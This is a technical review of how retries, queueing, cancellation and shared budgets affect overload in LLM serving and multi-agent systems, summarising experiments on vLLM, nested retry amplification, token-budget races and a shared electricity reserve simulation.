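A proxy can combine coalescing with a budget, but the order of the two checks matters. On Qwen2.5, a proxy that checked the budget first refused more than 1,100 retries in each run, over half of them from calls whose execution was still live. A proxy that checked for a live execution first refused none. This order barely changed how many calls arrived within 120 seconds, but it raised the total share of later calls delivered by 8 to 15 percentage points.

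### Shorter queues and newest-first service

vLLM has a queue cap that refuses new work once the total number of waiting and running executions reaches a set limit. When Zhang and Wang set the cap to 338, the number of calls the server could complete in 120 seconds, service recovered in only one of two runs, with or without cancellation. With a cap of 100, or about 36 seconds of work, service recovered as soon as the recovery test could detect it.

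The server recovered faster but delivered only 41 percent of the calls sent during the pulse, compared with about 52 percent with no control. vLLM refuses a call immediately without specifying a waiting time, so a client can use up its four attempts within about ten seconds, while the queue is still full. In each run, 477 calls failed this way, almost all of them from the pulse.

Zhang and Wang also set a cap of 100 executions at the proxy, which held further executions in its own queue and dropped them when their clients left. With cancellation on and the oldest calls served first, service did not recover, even when the proxy also refused attempts it estimated would miss their deadline.

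Serving the newest calls first did restore service. A new call has nearly all of its 120 seconds left, so the server can finish it in time. The proxy used this order whenever more than 50 executions were waiting, and the server delivered 93 to 94 percent of the pulse's calls, many of them late. Facebook's services also serve the newest requests first once a queue forms, because the users who sent the oldest requests may already have left.

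Of the 137 runs in the study, 80 recovered. In all 80, the proxy created executions more slowly than the server could complete them from two minutes after the pulse onward. One other run met this condition but did not recover. The number of attempts predicted recovery poorly, because an attached or refused retry puts almost no load on the server.

### Prompt answers or complete answers

The best control depends on whether a late answer is still useful. One set of runs on Qwen2.5 compared the main options directly.

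| Control | Cancellation | Calls from the pulse delivered within 840 seconds | Later calls answered within 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry budget | Off | 54% | 82% |
| Retry budget | On | 51–53% | 99% |
| Coalescing | After 10 seconds | 100% | 89% |

The budget with cancellation abandons about half of the pulse's calls but serves nearly all later ones promptly. Coalescing answers every call, but some later ones wait longer while the server clears its backlog. Coalescing is the better choice for an agent in the middle of a long task, which usually can't continue without its answer and may lose the work it has already done if it fails. A budget may be better for live chat or search suggestions, which lose their value within seconds.

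With cancellation off, coalescing delivered more calls than the retry budget did, and more calls on time, on all three models.

The evidence comes from one version of vLLM on one type of GPU. Each call contained about 12,000 random tokens, and none continued an earlier conversation. Most comparisons rest on two to four runs, which usually agreed closely. Zhang and Wang did not test closed-loop clients, and a fixed group of agents would probably put less load on the server than the simulated clients did.

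OpenAI's Python library retries twice by default and waits up to 600 seconds for the next piece of an answer, so only a backlog of about ten minutes could start the same loop. Once it started, three attempts per call would still raise the load to 1.8 times capacity at the same base rate.

### What formal models predict

Several researchers have modelled metastable failure mathematically, mostly for ordinary web services. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) model a server as a Markov chain whose state consists of the number of requests in the system, u, and the number waiting to be retried, v. The chance of each next change depends only on the current values of u and v.

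The central quantity is the probability that a new request will time out. If the server completes μ requests a second and the timeout is τ seconds, this is roughly the chance that it completes no more than u requests in that time:

r(u) = Σ (μτ)^i e^(−μτ) / i!, summed from i = 1 to u.

New requests arrive at rate λ. A share r(u) of them will time out, and each of these adds one to the queue and one to the pool of future retries. Requests return from the pool to the queue at rate αv/τ, where α is ρ/(ρ + 1) and ρ is the number of retries allowed. As the queue grows, more requests time out and the pool grows, and the retries lengthen the queue further.

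In the main example, the server handles 10 requests a second, 9.5 arrive each second, the timeout is 9 seconds and each client retries up to three times. The server can complete about 90 requests within the timeout, so r(u) passes one half when the queue reaches about 90. In a simulation, the queue was still full 600 seconds after a 200-second surge. In the model, any such queue eventually drains, but the expected time to drain rises steeply once the queue can hold more than about 75 requests.

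Limiting the queue can therefore prevent the failure. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5, with a 5-second timeout and five retries. After a ten-minute surge, a server with a queue limit of 150 requests did not recover in the remaining half hour, while one with a limit of 35 did. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, within the timeout, but a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds.

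Zhang and Wang's results with vLLM's own cap fit the same rule. A cap of 338 allowed enough work to fill the whole timeout and gave mixed results, while a cap of 100 allowed less than a third as much, and service recovered both times.

Longer timeouts also help in these models, because fewer requests time out. In the example with 9.5 requests a second, the server could get stuck after a surge when the timeout was between about 5 and 10 seconds. With longer timeouts, it returned to a short queue. But a client with a long timeout takes longer to notice that a request is really lost.

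Limiting each call to a few retries may not prevent overload. With R retries per call, the worst-case load is R + 1 times the rate of new calls, so if new calls arrive at 0.6 times capacity, a single retry each can raise the load to 1.2 times capacity. Farahbakhsh and colleagues, whose simulated clients retry without limit, give a threshold for the number of pending requests. If a server handles s requests per step, r new ones arrive per step and each pending request is retried every T steps, then P pending requests add P/T requests per step. The server can keep up only while P is below (s − r)T, which in their example is (35 − 30) × 4, or 20 requests. The threshold is higher when the server has more spare capacity or clients wait longer before retrying.

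They also prove that, under their assumptions, a metastable failure requires a cycle in which each component can make the next one worse. Coalescing appears to break this cycle, since a retry that attaches to existing work adds nothing to the server's queue. A retry budget leaves the cycle in place but limits how much load retries can add.

None of these models would have predicted that cancellation would fail. Zhang and Wang's traces suggest that removing a request after its client gives up can leave the server working on requests that are about to expire. In the Markov model, abandoned requests stay in the queue, so removing them looks like an obvious improvement.

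### Metastable failures in cloud systems

Metastable failures caused long outages in cloud services well before agents became common. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 such failures at 11 organisations. They attribute at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade to metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they found. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM in June 2021 lasted more than three days.

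Engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration or a software bug, triggered about 45 percent of these failures, and load surges triggered about a third. A retry budget would help in either case because it limits retries regardless of the trigger. In more than half of the incidents, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for instance by dropping or throttling requests, before the service recovered. Huang and colleagues had to judge from incomplete reports whether a failure was metastable, and companies mainly publish reports on severe incidents, so the figures are weak evidence of how common such failures are overall.

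How much operators must cut the load depends partly on the length of the queue. In the example with 9.5 requests a second, Alvaro and colleagues found that throttling arrivals to 8 a second brought a quick recovery. The queue in that example could hold only 100 requests, or about 10 seconds of work, so even when it was full, the wait was barely longer than the timeout. A server with a much longer queue would need a deeper cut.

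### Overload that needs no retries

Agents can also keep a server overloaded without retrying. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded coding-agent sessions on SGLang, another program for serving models. They used one H100 GPU to process prompts and another to generate answers. An agent sends its whole conversation with each call, and 98 percent of the prompt tokens in these sessions had already appeared in the previous call.

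Lu and colleagues doubled the rate of new sessions from 3.3 to 6.6 a minute for ten minutes, then returned it to normal. Over the next hour, useful throughput was 17 sessions an hour, compared with 138 in a run without the surge. The share of prompt tokens found in the key-value cache fell from 95 to 27 percent. After a surge of 33 percent, the server recovered within twenty minutes.

The extra sessions had filled the cache, so the server had to reprocess whole conversations, as in the CONCUR tests. This slowed every call and kept each session open longer, while new sessions continued to arrive and crowded the cache further. To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues created a burst of short sessions and ended them all at once when the burst was over. Service recovered within two minutes. When they let the same sessions finish on their own, the number of other active sessions kept growing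 even after the last session in the burst had ended.

Their model follows the number of active sessions, N:

dN/dt = λ − X(N)/K,

where λ is the rate at which sessions start, X(N) is the number of calls the server completes per unit of time and K is the average number of calls in a session. At first X rises with N, because more agents are making calls. Once the conversations together take up about twice the size of the cache, X falls sharply. The same arrival rate can then lead to either of two outcomes. Below a tipping point N returns to a normal level, and above it sessions arrive faster than they finish.

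Recovery from this state can require a large cut in load. In one simulated deployment, Lu and colleagues started with new sessions arriving at half the rate that would overload the server, then quadrupled arrivals for ten minutes. The server recovered in every run when they then cut arrivals to 10 percent of the overload rate, but in no run when they cut them to 20 percent.

A retry budget cannot help here, because the extra work comes from first attempts. Lu and colleagues propose BASIN, which uses admission control like CONCUR but applies it to whole sessions. It predicts how long each agent's conversation will become, reserves cache space for it, and holds back new sessions that would not fit. If sessions keep arriving faster than the server can complete them, BASIN sheds some of the waiting sessions. A prototype on Nvidia H200 GPUs achieved 1.2 to 1.7 times the useful throughput of the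 best existing system in the comparison. The prototype did not predict conversation lengths, and Lu and colleagues tested prediction only in simulation.

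## Retries that multiply along a chain of services

The retry budget that Zhang and Wang tested worked at one proxy in front of one server. An agent's request often passes through several programs, each with its own retry loop. Suppose an agent runs a search. Its framework (the library that carries out its calls) contacts a gateway (a proxy that forwards calls for many agents). The gateway calls a search tool, which queries a database that is down. The tool tries the database four times before it reports an error. If the gateway, the framework and the model also each try four times before giving up, the database receives 4^4, or 256, queries for one step of one task.

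Google's chapter *Addressing Cascading Failures* makes the same calculation for three layers and gets 64 queries. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gets 243 for five layers with three attempts each. These are worst cases, in which every attempt fails.

### Expected load and worst case

Mehan and Saluja, in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, calculate the average load instead. Suppose each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the caller retries up to n times. The first attempt always happens. The first retry happens only if that attempt fails, which has probability p, the second only if both fail, which has probability p², and so on. The expected number of attempts is therefore

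1 + p + p² + … + p^n = (1 − p^(n+1))/(1 − p).

With p = 0.5 and n = 3, this is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or 1.875 attempts per request.

Retries multiply along a chain of d tiers, where each tier is a service whose caller retries up to n times. If attempts fail with probability p at every tier and each attempt makes one call to the next tier, the last service receives an average of ((1 − p^(n+1))/(1 − p))^d attempts per request. With p = 0.5 and n = 3, three tiers give 1.875³, or about 6.6. This is an upper bound, because an attempt that fails before it calls the next tier adds no load there.

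The factors multiply in this way only if every tier fails at the same rate. If only the last service fails, the innermost loop usually succeeds, so the outer loops rarely retry. Three nested loops of four attempts each allow up to 64 calls to the last service and stop at the first success. If each call fails independently with probability p, the average number of calls is (1 − p^64)/(1 − p).

| Chance that an attempt fails | Attempts with one tier | Attempts at the last of three tiers, all failing at this rate | Attempts at the last of three tiers, only the last failing |
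|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 6.59 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 3.44 | 40.7 | 9.99 |
| 99% | 3.94 | 61.2 | 47.4 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 | 64 |

Extra retry loops around a single faulty service therefore add little load while half of the attempts still succeed. They become dangerous when nearly every attempt fails, as happens when the service is down or badly overloaded. In Mehan and Saluja's opening example, the last of three services fails half its requests and may receive about nine times its normal traffic. Nine times is the worst case for two nested loops of three attempts each. With independent failures, the average would be about twice the normal traffic.

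### Nested loops in agent programs

In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) measured nested retries in Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi wrote. A harness is the program around a model that sends its requests, runs its tools and handles failures. Joshi placed a relay in front of Crewroom that answered every request with an overload error. The inner loop tried each request three times, and the outer loop ran six rounds with a wait between them, so each of three runs sent 18 requests in about 260 seconds before giving up.

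The harness's log recorded the failure as "after 3 attempts". The counter in the chat window restarted every round, so it never went past the second try. An operator who relied on the log would have underestimated the load by a factor of six. The window also showed a stopping time about five minutes too late, because it displayed a ten-minute deadline but a separate limit on rounds ended the attempt first.

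Joshi tested one program with artificial faults, so the result shows how nested loops can behave but not how often they cause trouble. Logs from about three weeks of one person's use of Crewroom contain 38 retried requests and 320 completed turns. The harness started logging turns later than retries, so the actual ratio of retries to turns was even lower.

Standard libraries make it easy to nest retries. Klymenko (2026), in *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks*, tested Spring AI and LangChain4j, which connect Java programs to language models. By default, Spring AI retries a failed call three times and LangChain4j twice. A programmer who wraps either in a general-purpose retry library adds a second retry loop, and gateways such as LiteLLM can add a third. With three attempts in the wrapper, four in Spring AI and three in a gateway, one call could reach the provider 36 times.

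Klymenko's remedy is to set the framework's own retries to zero and make every retry decision in one layer, where the program sends its HTTP requests. With default settings, Spring AI took 243 seconds to give up on a simulated provider that never answered, and LangChain4j took 181. With the new layer, both gave up after three attempts and about 10 seconds. Most of that saving came from a timeout of 3 seconds instead of 60. The layer cannot control retries in a gateway outside the program.

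Some loops are harder to recognise as retries. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web-searching agents, allows five retries for model requests, two attempts for a process that fails, and three automatic resumptions from a saved state. A restarted process can go through all the inner retries again. Failed web searches are not retried automatically, but the model receives the error and may search again. Every layer below treats that search as a new call.

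### Retry settings in open-source projects

Mehan and Saluja also looked at how programmers configure retries. They searched GitHub for popular projects on microservices (programs split into small services that call one another) or distributed systems, and analysed the first 200 of 1,000 results. All 200 were Python projects, although nearly half of the 1,000 were written in Go. An automated search found explicit retry code in 23 of the 200 projects. These contained 113 retry configurations, excluding tests and documentation.

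Only one of the 113 configurations randomised its delay, and 35 retried with no delay at all. Of the 73 that stated a maximum number of retries, 32 allowed more than five. None of the 23 projects coordinated retries between services, so nothing in their code would stop several tiers from retrying at once.

The sample is too narrow to show how common these habits are. One project supplied 23 of the configurations, and the top three supplied 44 percent. Mehan and Saluja examined 30 of the projects where the search had found nothing, and ten contained retry code, which suggests that about 41 percent of all the projects retry. The search also missed settings kept in configuration files. The result does not carry over directly to agent software either. For example, *EffGen* (2026), an agent framework, randomises its retry delays by default.

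### A budget that follows the failure rate

To limit retries along a whole chain, Mehan and Saluja propose adaptive retry budgeting. Each tier keeps a budget, B, which starts at 0.2, and an estimate, f, of the recent failure rate. The rules are as follows:

- After every request, f becomes 0.9f + 0.1 if the request failed and 0.9f if it succeeded.
- When a request fails, the tier gives up if B has run out or if the service below has signalled overload. Otherwise, it retries with probability min(B, 1 − f). Each retry lowers B by 1/λ, where λ is the normal number of requests per second.
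- Once a second, B halves if f is above 0.3 or the service below has signalled overload. If there is no such signal and f is below 0.05, B rises by 0.1, up to its maximum of 0.2.

A service sends the overload signal, described in the previous section, when its queue or processor is nearly full. The signal can travel in the headers of ordinary replies, so it needs no extra messages. Callers that receive it stop retrying before they have seen many failures of their own.

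In a severe fault, these rules stop almost all retries. If 60 percent of requests fail, f stays near 0.6 and B halves about once a second. After four seconds, B is at most 0.0125, and a failed request has about a 1 in 80 chance of being retried.

The rules are also strict when faults are mild. Since B never exceeds 0.2, at most one failure in five leads to a retry on average. By comparison, a fixed budget of 10 percent of first attempts would allow every retry at a steady failure rate of 5 percent.

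### Five services in simulation

Mehan and Saluja tested the budget on a simulated chain of five services, such as an online shop might use, from a public interface down to a database. Each service could handle 1,000 requests a second and normally received 500. The standard retry policy allowed up to three retries per call, after waits of 100, 200 and 400 milliseconds plus a random delay. They ran each combination of policy and fault 100 times.

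| Fault | Success with no retries | Success with standard retries | Success with adaptive budget | Load with standard retries, relative to none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third service fails 50% of requests | 71.7% | 61.0% | 70.8% | 1.18 |
| Failures in fourth and fifth rise from 10% to 70% | 65.4% | 55.1% | 64.4% | 1.19 |
| Third, fourth and fifth all fail 60% | 55.4% | 41.5% | 54.9% | 1.34 |

The adaptive budget removed nearly all the harm that standard retries caused. It did not beat having no retries in any scenario, so the simulation does not support the paper's claim that the budget still recovers from transient faults. A circuit breaker that stopped calls for 30 seconds once half of them failed did about as well as the budget, and Mehan and Saluja acknowledge that it is simpler. They prefer the budget because it reduces retries gradually, while a breaker can make the load swing as it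 opens and closes.

They attribute the harm to competition for places in the queue. Retries crowd out new requests and use processing time before they fail, and at high failure rates many of these retries could never have succeeded. This explanation does not fit the first scenario well. If half of the attempts at the third service fail independently, allowing three retries raises its load from 500 to about 938 requests a second, which it can still handle. Only one request in 16 would fail all four attempts, so retries should have helped.

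The success rate may be lower with standard retries because of how the simulation counts success. In every scenario, multiplying the success rate with standard retries by the relative load gives almost exactly the success rate with no retries. In the third scenario, 41.5 percent times 1.34 is 55.6 percent. The paper does not define the success rate, but this would happen if it were successes divided by attempts, and if retries added attempts but no successes. If so, standard retries wasted capacity but left the number of successful requests about the same.

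The measured load of 1.34 was also far below the roughly 10.3 (2.18³) that the formula predicts for three tiers that each fail 60 percent of requests. Mehan and Saluja attribute the gap mainly to finite queues, since a full queue drops requests that would otherwise have caused more calls further down the chain. Backoff spread the retries over time, and the runs ended before the load reached the steady state that the formula describes. Another likely reason is that some attempts failed before calling the next service. The formula can rank retry settings by risk, but it forecasts actual load poorly.

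### When retries pay

A retry makes sense when the next attempt will probably succeed and the service has spare capacity. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends retries for failures that are rare or short-lived. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a survey by the monitoring company Datadog in which 5 percent of calls to language models returned errors. If errors were independent, an agent that needed 100 successful calls per task and stopped at the first error would finish about 0.6 percent of its tasks. Allowing up to three retries per call would raise that to more than 99.9 percent and add only about 5 percent to the load. Real errors often cluster during outages or when a caller hits a rate limit, so the actual gain is smaller.

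Some failures are permanent, and a retry only wastes a call. A request with an invalid key, for example, will fail every time. Klymenko found that LangChain4j tried a call three times when the response arrived with a success code but in an unreadable format. On a commercial API, the customer might pay for all three responses.

Retrying can also repeat an action that has already taken place. After a timeout, the caller does not know whether a tool has already published a software release, for example. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as safe in two cases, when there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect, or when the request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

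Four simulated software tasks tested whether models use such a key correctly. When the prompt also showed an invalid key, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid one in 39 of 40 decisions if the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 if it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. If the framework's code attached the key automatically, the choice would not depend on the prompt's wording.

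### Backoff and random delay

Exponential backoff lengthens the wait after each failure, and jitter randomises the wait so that callers that failed together don't all retry together. HiveMind adds a random delay to each wait, while Klymenko's layer randomises part of the wait itself. In Klymenko's tests the layer randomised half of each wait, so the first three waits lasted 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1 and 1 to 2 seconds.

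*ContinuityBench* (2026) describes what can happen without these measures. When one provider fails, 100 calls switch at once to a backup that might allow only 15 requests a minute. If every refused call waits exactly 2 seconds, they all return together and exhaust the limit again. The benchmark's own proxy stopped crashing after it adopted exponential backoff with up to a second of random delay, and a run of 750 requests finished without a dropped connection. The change both lengthened and randomized the waits, so the result does not show which mattered more. At 15 requests a minute, 100 calls need more than six minutes however they are spaced.

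Backoff does little against a long overload, as the *RetryGuard* comparison showed. When there are many independent clients, new ones keep arriving and don't know that others have backed off (Brooker, 2022). Backoff works better with a small, fixed group of agents that each send one request at a time, because each agent sends fewer requests when it waits.

Neither measure stops retries from multiplying. Each layer still makes all its attempts, but later and at less regular times, as IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* points out. Google and Amazon Builders' Library advise against retrying at several levels. Google also recommends a distinct error code for overload, so that callers can detect it and not retry. Amazon limits retries with a token bucket, a local store of permits. Each retry uses one permit, and once the store is empty, the client can retry only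 as fast as new permits arrive.

A retry at the top of the chain repeats all the work below it, including steps that had succeeded, while a retry next to the fault repeats only the call that failed. In the search example, letting only the tool retry would cut the worst case from 256 database queries to four, provided the model does not call the tool again.

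## Shared budgets for agents that draw on one pool

Limiting retries to one layer reduces the number of requests a failing call causes, but a group of agents can still spend far more than anyone intended. Long prompts, extra sub-agents and loops that never finish cost money even when every call succeeds. Unlike a retry budget, a shared budget limits these costs because it counts first attempts as well as retries.

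When one operator runs all the agents, the main difficulty is tracking usage correctly while many agents draw on the pool at once. When agents work for different owners, an owner may also gain by taking more than the others, so someone has to enforce the limit.

### Sixty-three overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects reports of agents that spent more than their operators intended. Khan searched the issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 entries from 2023 to April 2026. Users reported an overrun in 63 of them. In 28 others, a maintainer acknowledged that the software had no working limit. Another 14 were requests for a limit, and five were borderline.

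Khan also sorted the 110 entries by cause. Retry loops accounted for 27 and poor visibility of costs for 22. Growing prompts and storage accounted for 13 each. In 12 entries the software offered no overall spending limit, and 11 involved sub-agents that shared a budget. These counts are rough, because a second person who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately with Khan (Cohen's kappa was 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

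One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a fault in the step that compresses long conversations. The largest reported loss, also by a single user, was about €2,000. Developers often fixed such faults within a day or two of a report, but Khan found no case in which anyone stopped an overrun before it cost a user money. However, a prevented overrun would rarely appear in an issue tracker.

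The catalogue shows that overruns recur across many projects, but it doesn't show how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly for having reports of overruns. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular projects selected without regard to cost problems and found similar reports in 12. Only one person classified those reports.

### Ten agents and the last 20,000 tokens

Suppose a group has 20,000 tokens left and ten of its agents are each about to make a call that uses 15,000. Each agent checks the balance, finds that its call fits and sends it. The balance falls only when an answer arrives, so it doesn't yet reflect the other nine calls. Together the agents use 150,000 tokens, 130,000 more than the group had.

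Reservation prevents this by checking the balance and deducting the tokens for a call in one indivisible step, before the call goes out. The first agent reserves 15,000 tokens and leaves 5,000, so the other nine must wait or give up. When the answer arrives, the system returns any unused tokens to the pool.

Without reservation, the possible overshoot depends on how late the accounts are. Let D be the time between the start of a call and the moment its cost appears in the accounts. Let n be the largest number of calls that start within any period of length D, and c the largest cost of a call. When the system admits its last call, the accounts already include every call that started more than D earlier, and those costs are within the budget B. At most n calls are missing from the accounts, including the one just admitted. Therefore

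total spending ≤ B + n × c,

and the overshoot is at most n × c. In the example, this limit is 10 × 15,000, or 150,000 tokens, slightly above the actual overshoot of 130,000.

The maximum overshoot grows quickly with the number of agents. Fifty agents that each make one call every five seconds start 10 calls a second. If costs appear in the accounts 30 seconds late, 300 calls can start before any of their costs appear. At 15,000 tokens each, those calls can exceed the budget by 4.5 million tokens. A single agent that waits for each answer can overshoot by only one call if the cost appears with the answer.

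Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents that called Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call cost 0.023 cents, and each reservation was 0.031 cents.

| Control | Budget, cents | Sub-agents admitted, of 3 | Spent, cents | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the balance, call, then record the cost | 0.060 | 3 | 0.069 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance with a lock and reservation | 0.060 | 1 | 0.023 | 0 of 30 |
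| Budget split equally in advance, with reservation | 0.060 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split equally in advance, with reservation | 0.100 | 3 | 0.069 | 0 of 30 |

The model's settings made its answers nearly identical from run to run, so 30 runs provide little more evidence than one would. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism at one set of prices and does not estimate how often the race occurs in practice.

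Khan's own tool is a library for Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. The compiler rejects code that copies a budget or spends it twice, so a programmer who uses the library can't write this race by accident. The library enforces the spending limit by ordinary subtraction while the program runs. The locked balance in the table, written in Python, kept to the budget just as reliably. On single-agent tasks, a four-line Python counter also did as well as the Rust library.

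With a cap of 2 cents on Claude Sonnet 4, five existing setups using common agent software each overspent in all 30 runs, while Khan's library never did. Three of the five limited only the number of steps or turns, and the other two counted money after each call. In a separate test with a cap of 0.54 cents, limits on steps let spending reach about 14 times the cap.

### What a reservation leaves idle

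Nobody knows the exact cost of a call until the answer is complete, so a safe reservation has to be an upper bound. Khan's library estimates the length of the prompt, adds a safety margin, and assumes the answer will be as long as the caller allows. Across 5,190 calls, the default method reserved 2.5 times the actual cost at the median and 6.2 times on average. A tighter estimate lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the tokens exactly brought the median close to 1, but added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds per call.

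Large reservations limit how many calls can run at once. If a group has one dollar and each call costs one cent but reserves six, only 16 calls can run together, although the money would pay for 100. The operator of a prepaid account may also have to deposit more money. Khan estimates that 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents could tie up $3,000 to cover $500 of spending.

Some of the budget also goes unspent. In one of Khan's tests, an agent had 40 small tasks and a cap of 5 cents. The library admitted 22 tasks and refused the other 18, with 0.96 cents left. The average task had cost about 0.18 cents, so the remainder would have paid for five more. The library refused them because it reserved an average of 5.64 times the actual cost, or about 1.04 cents per task, which was more than the amount left.

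Agents can recover part of this loss by waiting for refunds. In the experiment with three sub-agents, the locked balance admitted only one call because two reservations came to 0.062 cents, more than the balance held. After the first answer, the refund raised the balance to 0.037 cents, enough to reserve a second call. A queue for refused calls would have let two of the three sub-agents finish within the same budget.

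A reservation guarantees the limit only if it is an upper bound on the call's usage. Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee because providers may bill for hidden reasoning that the caller's output limit does not cover. For these models, Khan recommends the provider's own reasoning controls as the main limit. The accounts can also be wrong if the provider reports usage incompletely or a caller cancels an answer before the final usage report arrives.

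Khan's library does not refund the reservation for a failed call, in case the provider charges for the call. This protects the limit, but repeated failures during an outage could exhaust the budget even if the provider charges little or nothing.

### Limits that follow the owner

A limit on each agent does not limit the total use of a group whose members can create more agents. If every agent may use 100,000 tokens, an agent that starts nine helpers can use a million between itself and them. The budget should therefore belong to whoever pays, such as a team or a customer, and cover every agent that works for them.

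A parent agent can give each helper part of its own remaining budget. In Khan's library, a split replaces the parent's budget with two smaller ones that add up to the same amount. A helper can split its part again, so the total stays the same however many agents the task creates. However, one agent cannot spend money from another's part. In the table above, a budget of 0.060 cents could pay for two calls, but it paid for none when split three ways.

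Alternatively, all the sub-agents can draw on one pool. Khan tested this with four sub-agents that shared a budget of 5 cents. Together they spent 4 cents, but one completed 11 calls and another only two, because the pool was first come, first served. An operator could combine the methods by reserving a minimum for each sub-agent and pooling the rest.

Limits that a provider enforces on a customer's account apply automatically to everything the customer runs on that account, and the customer's own software can't bypass them. But they don't usually distinguish between agents in one session, and they can't cover spending with several providers. Khan's library can distinguish between agents and cover several providers, but only within one running program. Agents on several machines need a common reservation service, which is another shared service they depend on. If it stops, the operator must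 either stop every agent or let them spend without a limit.

### Four electricity agents and one reserve

Reid and colleagues describe a pool of API credits that resets once a day. Each agent advances its own task by using the credits freely, so the pool runs out before it resets and even agents that used little have to stop. An operator who runs all the agents can correct this by changing their limits, but if the agents have different owners, no owner can correct it alone.

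*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated a similar problem with electricity. Each of four agents had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needed 10 kWh at night, so it was 2.75 kWh short in every round. It could store its surplus in a private battery or contribute it to a shared reserve. At night, it could switch off some of its demand and draw on the reserve. Any remaining need was met from the public grid, which was costly.

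The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started at 30. In each round it grew by

r × S × (1 − S/K),

where S is the amount in the reserve, K its capacity and r a growth rate. Growth is greatest when the reserve is half full, and then equals rK/4. Heavy use could also lower K. In the main test, the researchers varied only r, which gave a maximum growth of 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round. The four agents together were always 11 kWh short.

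Each agent had instructions to maintain its own electricity supply for as long as the run lasted. The instructions included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but no request to protect it. Each agent saw the reserve's level, capacity and expected growth, but could not communicate with the others or see what they had taken. Every run used four copies of one model and lasted 24 rounds, a number the agents did not know.

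The table shows how far the reserve fell below half of capacity, averaged over ten runs. A value of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below half, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Maximum growth per round, for a need of 11 kWh | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

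In the scarcest condition, agents practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. On average, this happened in round 14 with Grok, round 17 with Gemini and round 20 with GPT. At least 93 percent of the fallback electricity came in the second half of the run. The reserve also ran down when the researchers raised both growth and demand, so slow growth alone was not the cause.

The agents could have preserved the reserve by taking 1.83 kWh less per round, or about 0.46 kWh each, ignoring wear on its capacity. That is less than 5 percent of their night-time demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated a common policy that kept the reserve at or above half of capacity under the same rules.

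It is less clear that the agents lost out within the 24 rounds. Savings of 1.83 kWh per round add up to about 44 kWh, which the study's cost measure treats as equal to 22 kWh of fallback. The models used between 17 and 40 kWh of fallback on average, besides any demand they switched off. Depletion would have hurt them more in a longer run, because an empty reserve stops refilling itself.

Greater reasoning effort was the only change that helped, and it clearly helped only Gemini, reducing its shortfall in the scarcest condition from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT and Grok showed no clear improvement. The researchers did not test quotas, prices or communication.

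The experiment applies only partly to a model API. Heavy use of an API does not normally shrink the next minute's rate limit, and unused capacity is lost. The electricity reserve is closer to a pool of prepaid credits, which a few agents can empty for everyone. But a credit pool that resets daily refills completely, no matter how much the agents used the day before.

### Quotas, better planning and prices

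Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails when agents have different owners, because unrestrained agents soon take more than those that hold back. In the scarcest condition of the electricity example, an equal share of the reserve's maximum growth is 2.29 kWh per agent. If one agent keeps to that share while the other three each draw 2.75 kWh, the total of 10.54 kWh exceeds the maximum growth and the reserve shrinks. The agent that held back loses the reserve too, despite using less electricity.

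They conclude that the shared system has to enforce limits through quotas, rationing or prices. They also recommend automatic throttling when total use passes a threshold that the operator keeps secret so that agents can't exploit it. However, agents can't slow down in time if they can't see the limit approaching.

Their case rests on earlier research, including the GovSim simulations, in which language models usually exhausted a shared resource. The electricity experiment supports the claim that agents may overuse a resource without enforced limits, but it does not test whether greedy agents displace careful ones, because all four agents ran the same model with the same instructions.

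The same experiment also provides the best argument for relying on better planning. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how purely self-interested agents would act depending on how much weight they gave the future. When each round counted 95 percent as much as the one before, so that the weight halved after about 14 rounds, the agents preserved the reserve. At 90 percent, where the weight halved after about seven rounds, they drained it, with a shortfall of 0.582 in the scarcest condition, close to Grok's 0.576. In this model, even purely self-interested agents could preserve the reserve without a quota if they planned far enough ahead.

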